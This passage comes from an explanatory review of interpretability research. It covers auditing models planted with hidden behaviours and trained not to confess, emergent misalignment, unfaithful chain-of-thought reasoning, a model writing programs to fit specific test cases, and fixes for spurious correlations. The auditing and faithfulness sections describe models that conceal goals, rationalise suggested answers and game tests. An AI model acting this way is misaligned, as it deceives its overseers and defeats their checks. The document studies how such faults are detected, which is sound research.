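A single model might be unusually easy or hard to audit, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia in discussions of policy. They taught half of the models the behaviour with documents that described it, and the other half with example conversations. They also trained all the models not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method.

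An AI agent then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
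| Many answers for the model to continue from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Records of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools automate questioning. A second language model writes varied prompts, and the agent reads the target model's responses without looking at internal activations.

Tools that did use internal activations helped in one situation. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. With the tougher training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

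Sparse autoencoders helped the agent find one hidden behaviour, scepticism towards proposals to regulate AI, although the averages hide this success. In one set of runs, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, and in 8 of 16 when it could see features related to regulation and criticism of government. But it did better with automated text continuation, finding the behaviour in 15 of 16. In another case, the sparse autoencoder correctly showed features for programming problems, but the agent still failed to work out that the model was writing programs to fit specific test cases.

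The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a more capable agent might use such clues better. On the other hand, planted behaviours may leave clearer traces in the activations than faults that develop in ordinary training. That would help the interpretability tools, yet they mostly did worse in this comparison.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

OpenAI has used sparse autoencoders to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the company's first method for finding the cause. Researchers compared the model before and after fine-tuning, picked out the features whose activity had changed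 most, and tested which of these affected its answers.

OpenAI found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o, representing a toxic persona, that was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. They could make a model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening this feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features for a helpful assistant supported good behaviour and became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Comparing two models requires a version from before the fault appeared. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's more recent method, latent attribution, traces individual misaligned answers back to features.

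Anyone who talked to the model could see the fault, but the features suggested that the fine-tuning had caused it by teaching the model to play a bad character. For models that reason in writing, reading the reasoning was an easier way to get the same idea, because it sometimes mentioned such a character. OpenAI says that reading a model's reasoning is useful for now but may not stay that way, and GPT-4o doesn't write out any reasoning before it answers.

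In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a simple alternative, linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations, much like the one that produces a concept vector. The probes, which need little computing power, were better than the sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

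*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for two tasks closer to fault-finding, detecting spurious correlations and finding poor-quality data. Sparse autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods did about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a pattern in which the improvements disappeared whenever the researchers tried hard to find a good alternative.

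Supporters of sparse autoencoders can object to these comparisons because training a probe requires knowing what to look for, while a sparse autoencoder might show people something they hadn't thought of. Karvonen and colleagues checked this argument against four published cases, including the Russian answer. In each case, a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, had suggested why a language model behaved oddly. Anthropic's model Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are not many, and someone still has to pick out the right guess, but the results suggest that it is fair to judge tools meant to generate ideas against a list of guesses from a language model.

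### The model's own reasoning

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer, known as its chain of thought, is the easiest explanation to get and to read. Being easy to read makes it plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine directly. According to the attribution graph, it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and presented that as the cosine, so that its working led to the suggested answer.

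Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and division moved the model's reply away from 0.8, which supports this account. But the researchers also changed the suggested answer in the prompt, and each time the reasoning ended at the new suggestion. That test would have exposed the fault by itself, without access to the model's internals.

Researchers often test faithfulness with hints like this. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure:

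1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the professor's option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Suppose the model switches its answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the professor in 12 of those 40. On a simple count, its reasoning is faithful 30% of the time. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes this way of counting, because reasoning that leaves out the hint can still faithfully describe other steps that led to the answer. Searching for mentions of the professor can also mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. These are fair points about faithfulness, but an engineer who wants to know why the answer changed still needs the explanation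 to mention the professor.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews other tests, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, put mistakes into it or paraphrase it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert a mistake into its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single faithfulness score for a model doesn't mean much. One study in the review found that three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. But the study used only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions, and all three models are now old.

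High scores on hint tests may also fail to carry over to other settings. Karvonen and colleagues cite Hase and Potts (2026) on a method for training models to reason more faithfully. The method improved results by 35 percentage points when the prompt contained a hint, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

### Faults that nobody planted

In both hint experiments and auditing games, researchers plant the causes themselves. To study faults that arise naturally, Karvonen and colleagues built a program called CHIVE, which runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and looks for odd behaviour. When it finds some, an AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

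In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code. The function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong answer, such as a range of 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 attempts. The misleading names had caused the mistake, because errors fell to 1 in 30 when the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b". An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

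The researchers then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Sometimes Opus could also use a tool that reads the investigated model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations in words. None of these tools improved Opus's predictions. The result was the same for both models they investigated, and when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

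The tools improved some of Opus's predictions but misled it about as often. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, without connecting them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A planted behaviour is easier to spot because it can show up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The concepts "max" and "min", however, would probably appear in Gemma's activations whether or not they caused the error.

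The researchers didn't test attribution graphs, which might do better because they are designed to show which features influence which others. They also didn't let the tools change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict.

Asking a model about itself had no advantage over asking another model, either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's, with the same training data about each model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that either used private knowledge of its own workings. The researchers also trained models to explain their behaviour freely. These explanations helped weaker language models predict what the explained model would do, but misled stronger ones with confident,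 specific claims that were often wrong.

For faults like these, an engineer should edit the prompt and run the model again. Interpretability tools would be most valuable where no edit can settle the question, and Anthropic already uses them in such cases. Karvonen and colleagues cite the system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026). For these reports, Anthropic used the tools to look for thoughts that a model doesn't express, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Most of the findings come with warnings about how far to trust them. The CHIVE results are a good reason for those warnings, because the tools tested there added nothing even on questions that researchers could check.

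## Can people repair a model by correcting its reasons?

Once engineers know that a model relies on the wrong thing, they can change the training data, as Selvaraju and colleagues did when they balanced the genders in their images of doctors and nurses. When suitable data don't exist or cost too much, people can instead correct the model's reasons by marking what should not matter and training the model further to discourage it from using that information. This has produced large gains on examples where the spurious signal no longer predicts the label. But somebody usually has to identify the signal first, and a better-looking heatmap afterwards doesn't prove that the repair worked.

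### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a person's marks to the loss, the number that training makes as small as possible. Each image has a mask A, with a 1 for every pixel that should not matter and a 0 for every other pixel. The loss for one image is

−Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log ŷₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term is the prediction error. ŷₖ is the probability the model gives to category k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. The term is small when the correct category gets a high probability.
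- The second term is the penalty for wrong reasons. For each marked pixel x_d, it squares the gradient of the summed log probabilities. Unmarked pixels add nothing, because their gradients are multiplied by 0.
- The third term keeps the model's parameters θ small. This is a common precaution against memorising the training data and has nothing to do with explanations.

For example, suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p for one of two categories, using the standard logistic function. The gradient in the second term is then (1 − 2p)w for a pixel with weight w. A person has marked one pixel, in the corner. One version of the model gives it a weight of 2 and another gives it a weight of 0. Leaving out the third term, the loss is:

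| | Uses the corner pixel | Ignores the corner pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct category | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Prediction error | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| Gradient for the corner pixel | (1 − 1.8) × 2 = −1.6 | 0 |
| Penalty, with λ₁ = 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.6² = 0.256 | 0 |
| Total | 0.361 | 0.223 |

The penalty makes training favour the version that doesn't use the corner pixel, even though the version that does has a lower prediction error.

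The usual way to choose a setting such as λ₁, trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on held-back data, doesn't work if those data contain the same spurious signal. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. If λ₁ is much too high, the prediction error has little effect on training and the model does no better than guessing.

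The researchers tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, while the same kind of network got 96% on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares, the network trained with the penalty also got 96%. Later methods may do better. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) uses a different way of training from given reasons and reports higher accuracy than a gradient penalty on three datasets with spurious features.

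The penalty can also help someone who doesn't know what to mark. Ross and colleagues trained a network, marked the pixels with the largest gradients, and trained another network to avoid using them. They repeated this several times so an expert could choose the network with the best reasons. On the digits, the second network already recovered full accuracy, although some later ones used the grey squares again.

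### Explanatory interactive learning

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, built such corrections into a repeated exchange, which they call explanatory interactive learning:

1. A program picks an example and shows a person the model's answer with an explanation.
2. If the answer is wrong, the person corrects it.
3. If the answer is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part.
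4. The program turns the marks into a gradient penalty, or into extra training examples in which the marked part is random and the label stays the same.
5. The program retrains the model and picks another example.

Ordinary labelling lacks the third step, because a person who sees only a correct answer has nothing to correct. The extra examples work with any type of model, including one without usable gradients. On pictures of clothing with grey squares in the corners, adding one altered copy of each image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. But a program took the person's place in this test, and it marked every irrelevant part perfectly. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) notes that work on correcting models typically assumes high-quality feedback, which real users may not provide.

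The main application was plant disease. The researchers photographed discs cut from healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet leaves, which lay on a nutrient gel. Their hyperspectral camera recorded many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. A network told the two groups apart with 99% accuracy, which seemed suspiciously high for a difficult task. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that for infected leaves the network focused on the gel, even when the leaf had visible spots. The gel did reflect light differently in the two groups, but that difference would not help diagnose a plant in a field.

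A plant scientist decided that the background should never matter, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf and retrained the network with a penalty for relying on it. They had no photographs in which the background gel was uninformative, so they also tested the network on images with the gel replaced by an average value.

| Accuracy | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
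| Original images | 99% | 95% |
| Gel replaced with the average of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Gel replaced with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

Guessing would score 50% here. The correction clearly made the network less dependent on the gel, but it may not have removed the dependence completely. The corrected network still lost 8 to 13 percentage points when the gel changed, although some of that loss could come from the edited images being strange.

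The correction worked less well for a network trained on ordinary colour photographs. Its accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but it kept using the background under every setting the researchers tried. They suggest that infected tissue is easier to recognise at wavelengths that a colour photograph doesn't record. Penalising a network for using the wrong features can only correct its reasons if the images also contain relevant features that it can learn.

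### Editing the images

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) changed the training images instead of penalising gradients. In its example, a model detected tennis rackets in 86.6% of the racket photographs that also showed people, but in only 41.2% of those without people. Hiding the people changed the model's answer about the racket 63% of the time. A program ran this test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the answer about the other at least 40% of the time. A person then only had to decide which of these links were spurious.

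The method breaks a link by adding edited photographs until the spurious object no longer predicts the label. Suppose a training set contains 90 photographs with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person, and 90 with neither. The method adds edited versions of these photographs, with a racket or person removed or inserted, until every group has 90. Edits leave traces, such as a grey box where a person used to be. If grey boxes appeared only in photographs with rackets, they would become a new spurious signal, so the method tries to add equal numbers of edited photographs with and without rackets.

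The results varied widely. Plumb and colleagues measured average precision, a score out of 100, with the photographs weighted so that the spurious object gave no help. Repairing all 29 links at once raised the score only from 46.2 to 47.3. In another task, a model had to tell runways from streets and relied on aeroplanes. Repairing that one link raised the score from 48.9 to 83.2, but the score on the original mix of photographs fell from 95.0 to 92.8. In controlled tests, image editing worked better than five earlier repair methods, including the gradient penalty. However, it requires outlines of the objects in each photograph, or another way to add and remove them.

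### Switching off internal features

Extra data and edited images help little when nobody can get examples that break the link. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied such a case in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their classifier used a small language model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman.

Their method, SHIFT, uses a sparse autoencoder to split the language model's activations into features. The researchers estimated which features contributed most to the classifier's answers. A person then looked at what each of these features responded to and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to someone's profession. The test data contained equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

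| | Accuracy overall | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features switched off | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Features switched off, then classifier retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The repair worked nearly as well as balanced data would have, without using any. People also didn't have to suspect in advance that the model was using gender. They only had to recognise a gender feature when they saw it. This makes it the most impressive of these repairs, but gender is easy to recognise and the language model had only 70 million parameters. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that sparse autoencoders often fail on data unlike their training data, which is where a repair matters most.

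### Comparison with repairs that use no explanation

Engineers can also repair a model without explaining it, as long as they know which training examples break the spurious link. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared two such repairs with three based on explanations:

- Deep feature reweighting retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. A group here is a combination of label and signal, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark.
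- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does badly.
- P-ClArC finds a concept vector for the spurious signal and removes that direction from the activations.
- RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation makes images that change the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct label really changed. If it didn't, the image joins the training data with its original label.

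Most of the training sets had just 800 images, with only eight in each group that broke the link. These were some of the accuracies for the worst group, with the spurious signal in brackets:

| | No repair | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
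| Cancer (hospital's colour tint) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Cancer, with a weaker link to the tint | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Stage of ovarian follicles (size) | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A repair based on explanations had the highest average accuracy across groups on eight of the nine datasets, and the counterfactual method came first on six. But Bender helped to develop that method, and its teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, whereas in practice a human expert would have to judge the images. Reweighting was also at a disadvantage, because it is meant to use fresh data but usually had only 32 images, nearly all of which the network already classified correctly. It did much better on the follicles, where it had 372. Explanations therefore seem most useful when examples that break the link are very scarce.

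All the methods except the counterfactual one require a group label for each image. Delzer and Bender tried to infer these labels by clustering heatmaps with spectral relevance analysis, but they couldn't get usable groups for four of the nine datasets. On the follicles, using RR-ClArC with the imperfect inferred groups lowered the network's average group accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%.

### When the heatmap improves but the model doesn't

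A model can learn to produce an acceptable heatmap while still using the signal. Suppose the marked corner pixel is always either black (0) or white (1), and the model's output jumps when the pixel's value passes 0.5. The output is flat around 0 and 1, so the gradient for that pixel is zero on every training image, and so is the penalty. A gradient heatmap would leave the corner dark, even though changing the pixel from black to white would change the answer.

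Penalising the gradients behind Grad-CAM could also leave a network able to use the gel. Each position in the network's last convolutional layer can draw on a wide area of the image, so information about the gel could reach positions over the leaf, where the penalty doesn't apply. The heatmap would then highlight only the leaf.

Heatmaps can mislead even when the model hasn't been trained to improve them. Plumb and colleagues show a heatmap for a photograph of a tennis player that seems to show the model doesn't rely on the person to detect the racket. But when they removed the person, the model no longer detected the racket, and when they removed the racket instead, the model still "detected" one. If a model has been trained with a penalty for highlighting the wrong features in its heatmaps, a heatmap that looks right is even weaker evidence that the model doesn't rely on those features.

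Schramowski and colleagues nevertheless relied on heatmaps when they corrected a network that used the copyright tag to recognise horses. After the correction, the heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag and accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The fall may mean that the network used the tag less, but this isn't clear because the test images of horses still had tags. Pasting the tag onto pictures of other things would have been a better check.

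Adebayo and colleagues used a test of this kind, the spurious score, to confirm their planted faults. A successful repair should lower the score to about that of a model that never learned the spurious signal, regardless of how the heatmaps look.

The result also depends on the choice of edit. The uncorrected plant-disease network scored 81% with one replacement for the gel and 50% with the other, so a team that tried only the first would have badly underestimated the fault. A tougher test would put healthy leaves on gel from infected samples, and vice versa. Real photographs that break the link are better still, where they are available. Plumb and colleagues used only unedited photographs for their main measurements, so that a model couldn't score well by recognising traces of editing.

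## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on a model?

Explanations usually don't help much. In the best-known experiments, they left people's decisions about as accurate as before, and sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Explanations have rarely helped more than the model's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a confidence score. Some studies seemed to show otherwise because they measured something other than reliance.

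### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Most studies measure trust by asking people how much they trust a model, for example on a five-point scale. Reliance is whether people follow the model's advice, and whether their reliance is appropriate also depends on whether the advice was right. A doctor might say in a survey that she trusts a model and then overrule it, or she might distrust it but still follow its advice at the end of a long shift.

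Ratings of trust are common because they are easy to collect. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* identifies eight studies with a low risk of bias. In one, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM heatmaps high ratings for trust. In another, 118 people reported more trust and satisfaction with counterfactual explanations than with two kinds of feature attribution. Neither result shows how those people would respond when the model's diagnosis is wrong.

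Measuring appropriate reliance takes two rates:

overreliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

underreliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

In a hypothetical example, a person makes 100 decisions, each between two options, with advice from a model that is right 80 times. With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer.

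| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 78 + 2 = 80 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 90% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 2.5% |

The explanations made the person accept nearly every recommendation. The person followed six more right recommendations and six more wrong ones, so their accuracy stayed the same. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations made no difference.

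They cancel out only because the model is right 80% of the time. If a is the model's accuracy, o is overreliance and u is underreliance, then

accuracy of decisions = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

Suppose the person keeps the same habits with a better or worse model:

| Model's accuracy | Decisions without explanations | Decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.0% correct | 62.5% correct |
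| 80% | 80.0% correct | 80.0% correct |
| 95% | 87.5% correct | 93.1% correct |

If a model is very accurate, explanations that only make people more likely to follow its advice look successful when judged by the accuracy of people's decisions. The same explanations do harm if the model gets worse, for example when a hospital starts using it on a different group of patients. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, but a doctor may care far more about wrongly accepting an all-clear than about ordering an unnecessary scan.

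### Tests of something else

In the Grad-CAM trust test, 54 online workers favoured the more accurate of two networks. The test didn't measure overreliance or underreliance, because every answer the workers saw was right and they never had to accept or reject one.

The heatmaps did give the workers some information, since the two networks' answers were identical and gave no reason to prefer either. But Selvaraju and colleagues already knew that the better network scored 79.09 out of 100 on this kind of photograph and the other 69.20, and could more simply have told the workers. It is also unclear what the workers were responding to. They favoured the better network by 1.00 points even with heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a method that failed Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks. The workers may therefore have preferred cleaner-looking pictures, which can come from a network's structure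 rather than from anything it has learned.

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed a version of Grad-CAM that covers more of each object, and claimed that it "invokes greater trust" in the model. Their test was even further from measuring reliance. Thirteen people with no knowledge of the field looked at 250 photographs, each with a heatmap from each method, and picked the heatmap that best described the object or answered "same". Each photograph was worth one point, divided according to the votes. The new method got 109.69 points, the old one 56.08, and "same" 84.23.

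Those votes measure how plausible a heatmap looks. If a network recognises a snake by its head alone, a faithful heatmap would mark only the head, but people would probably vote for one that marked the whole snake. The photographs also came from the five categories the network did best on, so people had almost no reason to distrust it.

Later studies have repeated the mistake of leaving out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only in cases where the advice was correct. The title's claim holds for those cases, but when all the advice is correct, anything that makes people accept more of it improves accuracy. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have different effects.

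### An explanation with nothing left out

Perhaps explanations fail to help people because they are unfaithful to the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using a model simple enough to show in full. The researchers ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 online workers, and recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. The workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed weights and added up the results.

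Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and workers saw either its predictions alone or its predictions along with its weights, which are a perfectly faithful explanation.

In the first experiment, workers who could see the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other workers followed the eight-fact model with hidden weights. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the predictions.

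The researchers also included apartments on which the model made serious mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Workers who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than workers who couldn't, even though the weights should have made the mistake easier to spot. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to match the rest of the country, gave the same result.

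The researchers suspected that all the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. Their later experiments support this. When workers estimated every price before they saw the model, showing the weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth experiment, which didn't ask for estimates in advance, the harm returned, but it was not statistically significant when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

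These experiments also show how trust and reliance can come apart. In the first, workers were slightly more confident in the two-fact model with visible weights than in the eight-fact model with hidden ones, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Yet their own estimates differed from the two models' predictions by about the same amount. (The gap in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.)

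When people estimate a number, there is no simple count of recommendations followed. The distance between a person's final estimate and the model's prediction can also mislead, because the person might have chosen the same number without any advice. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore used a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

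Suppose the model predicts $1.4 million. One person starts at $1.0 million and moves to $1.3 million, which gives a weight of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Another starts at $1.3 million and stays there, which gives a weight of 0. Their final estimates are equally close to the model's prediction, but only the first person relied on it.

The researchers also found no significant difference on this measure between the two-fact model with visible weights and the eight-fact model with hidden ones. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either. Weight of advice measures only how much people rely on a model, so researchers have to compare it on good and bad predictions to learn whether that reliance is appropriate.

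The workers were not experts, and the researchers tested only one kind of model on one task. A professional valuer might have used the weights better. Still, the results are strong evidence that faithfulness alone isn't enough, because the explanation was completely faithful and people missed the mistake.

### Can a person and a model do better together?

If a person with a model does worse than the model alone, accuracy gives no reason to involve the person. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore looked for complementary performance, meaning that the two together are more accurate than either alone. They pointed out that earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations without achieving this. These are some of the results they collected:

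| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% correct | 74.6% correct |
| Guessing someone's income category | 65% correct | 75% correct | 73% correct |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% correct | 75% correct | 74% correct |
| Estimating house prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

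In the hotel study, people's accuracy on their own was close to chance and the model was right 87% of the time, so a message telling them to agree with the model would probably have raised their accuracy too. Results like these can't show that explanations help people recognise the model's mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues made the comparison harder by choosing examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each version of the experiment had about 100 people. Workers learned after each answer whether they were right. In the review tasks, they earned five cents for each correct answer and an extra bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%. Copying the model would not earn them the bonus, because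 it was right 84% of the time.

Some workers had no help. Others saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were mostly words that LIME had picked out as important. These were the results for beer reviews:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| Person with recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| The same, plus highlighted words for the recommended answer | 88% |

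So people and the model achieved complementary performance without explanations. The one-point difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The other two tasks followed the same pattern, with no significant benefit from explanations.

As in the invented example, overall accuracy was similar even though reliance changed. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made workers more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the model's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make workers wary of it.

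Confidence scores are hard to improve on because they can already show where a model is likely to be wrong. In each of the review tasks, the model made eight mistakes on 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. A worker could learn from the score alone that the model was wrong on 28% of those reviews and 4% of the rest. Highlighted words would add to this only if they helped the worker find the seven mistakes among the low-confidence reviews or the one mistake among the others. The researchers had first corrected the scores to match the model's real error rates, and uncorrected scores might be less useful.

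For the review tasks, one of the researchers chose convincing phrases by hand. Workers preferred these to the automatic highlights but were not significantly more accurate with them.

The logic questions are weaker evidence about explanations of a model. The researchers couldn't generate sensible explanations automatically, so they adapted a test preparation book's arguments for the correct answers and wrote matching arguments for the wrong ones. A good argument for a wrong answer is likely to mislead people, and it doesn't show how the model reached its recommendation. The study also can't show whether explanations work better than a recommendation alone, because everyone who had the model's help also saw its confidence.

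### Clinicians

Explanations added little to doctors' accuracy in one test, although doctors might use them better than online workers because they know which parts of a scan matter. The medical imaging review describes the test, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the conditions in that order, so even this small rise could have come from looking at the scans again.

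These averages don't show what happens when the model is systematically wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Regulatory guidance had recently called for models to come with explanations to limit the harm from their errors, and the researchers wanted to know whether explanations would do that.

In one study, clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause (HealthDay, 2023). They assessed two patients without AI, to establish a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps explaining those predictions.

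Showing clinicians a standard model's predictions with heatmaps raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline, a gain that includes the benefit of the predictions themselves. Deliberately biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and the heatmaps didn't fix this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps clearly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

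This is the most worrying result for the hope that explanations will act as a safeguard. The wrong advice misled trained people even though the fault was visible in the heatmaps. They may have been less careful than usual because they were judging written cases rather than treating patients. But staff on a busy ward also have little time to study a heatmap.

### The pooled evidence

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task, so it helps to combine many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many of the experiments tested several conditions, so together they produced 370 effect sizes.

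To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for studies with few people. A g of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
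| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The results varied widely, and about 98% of the variation in the second comparison came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular task.

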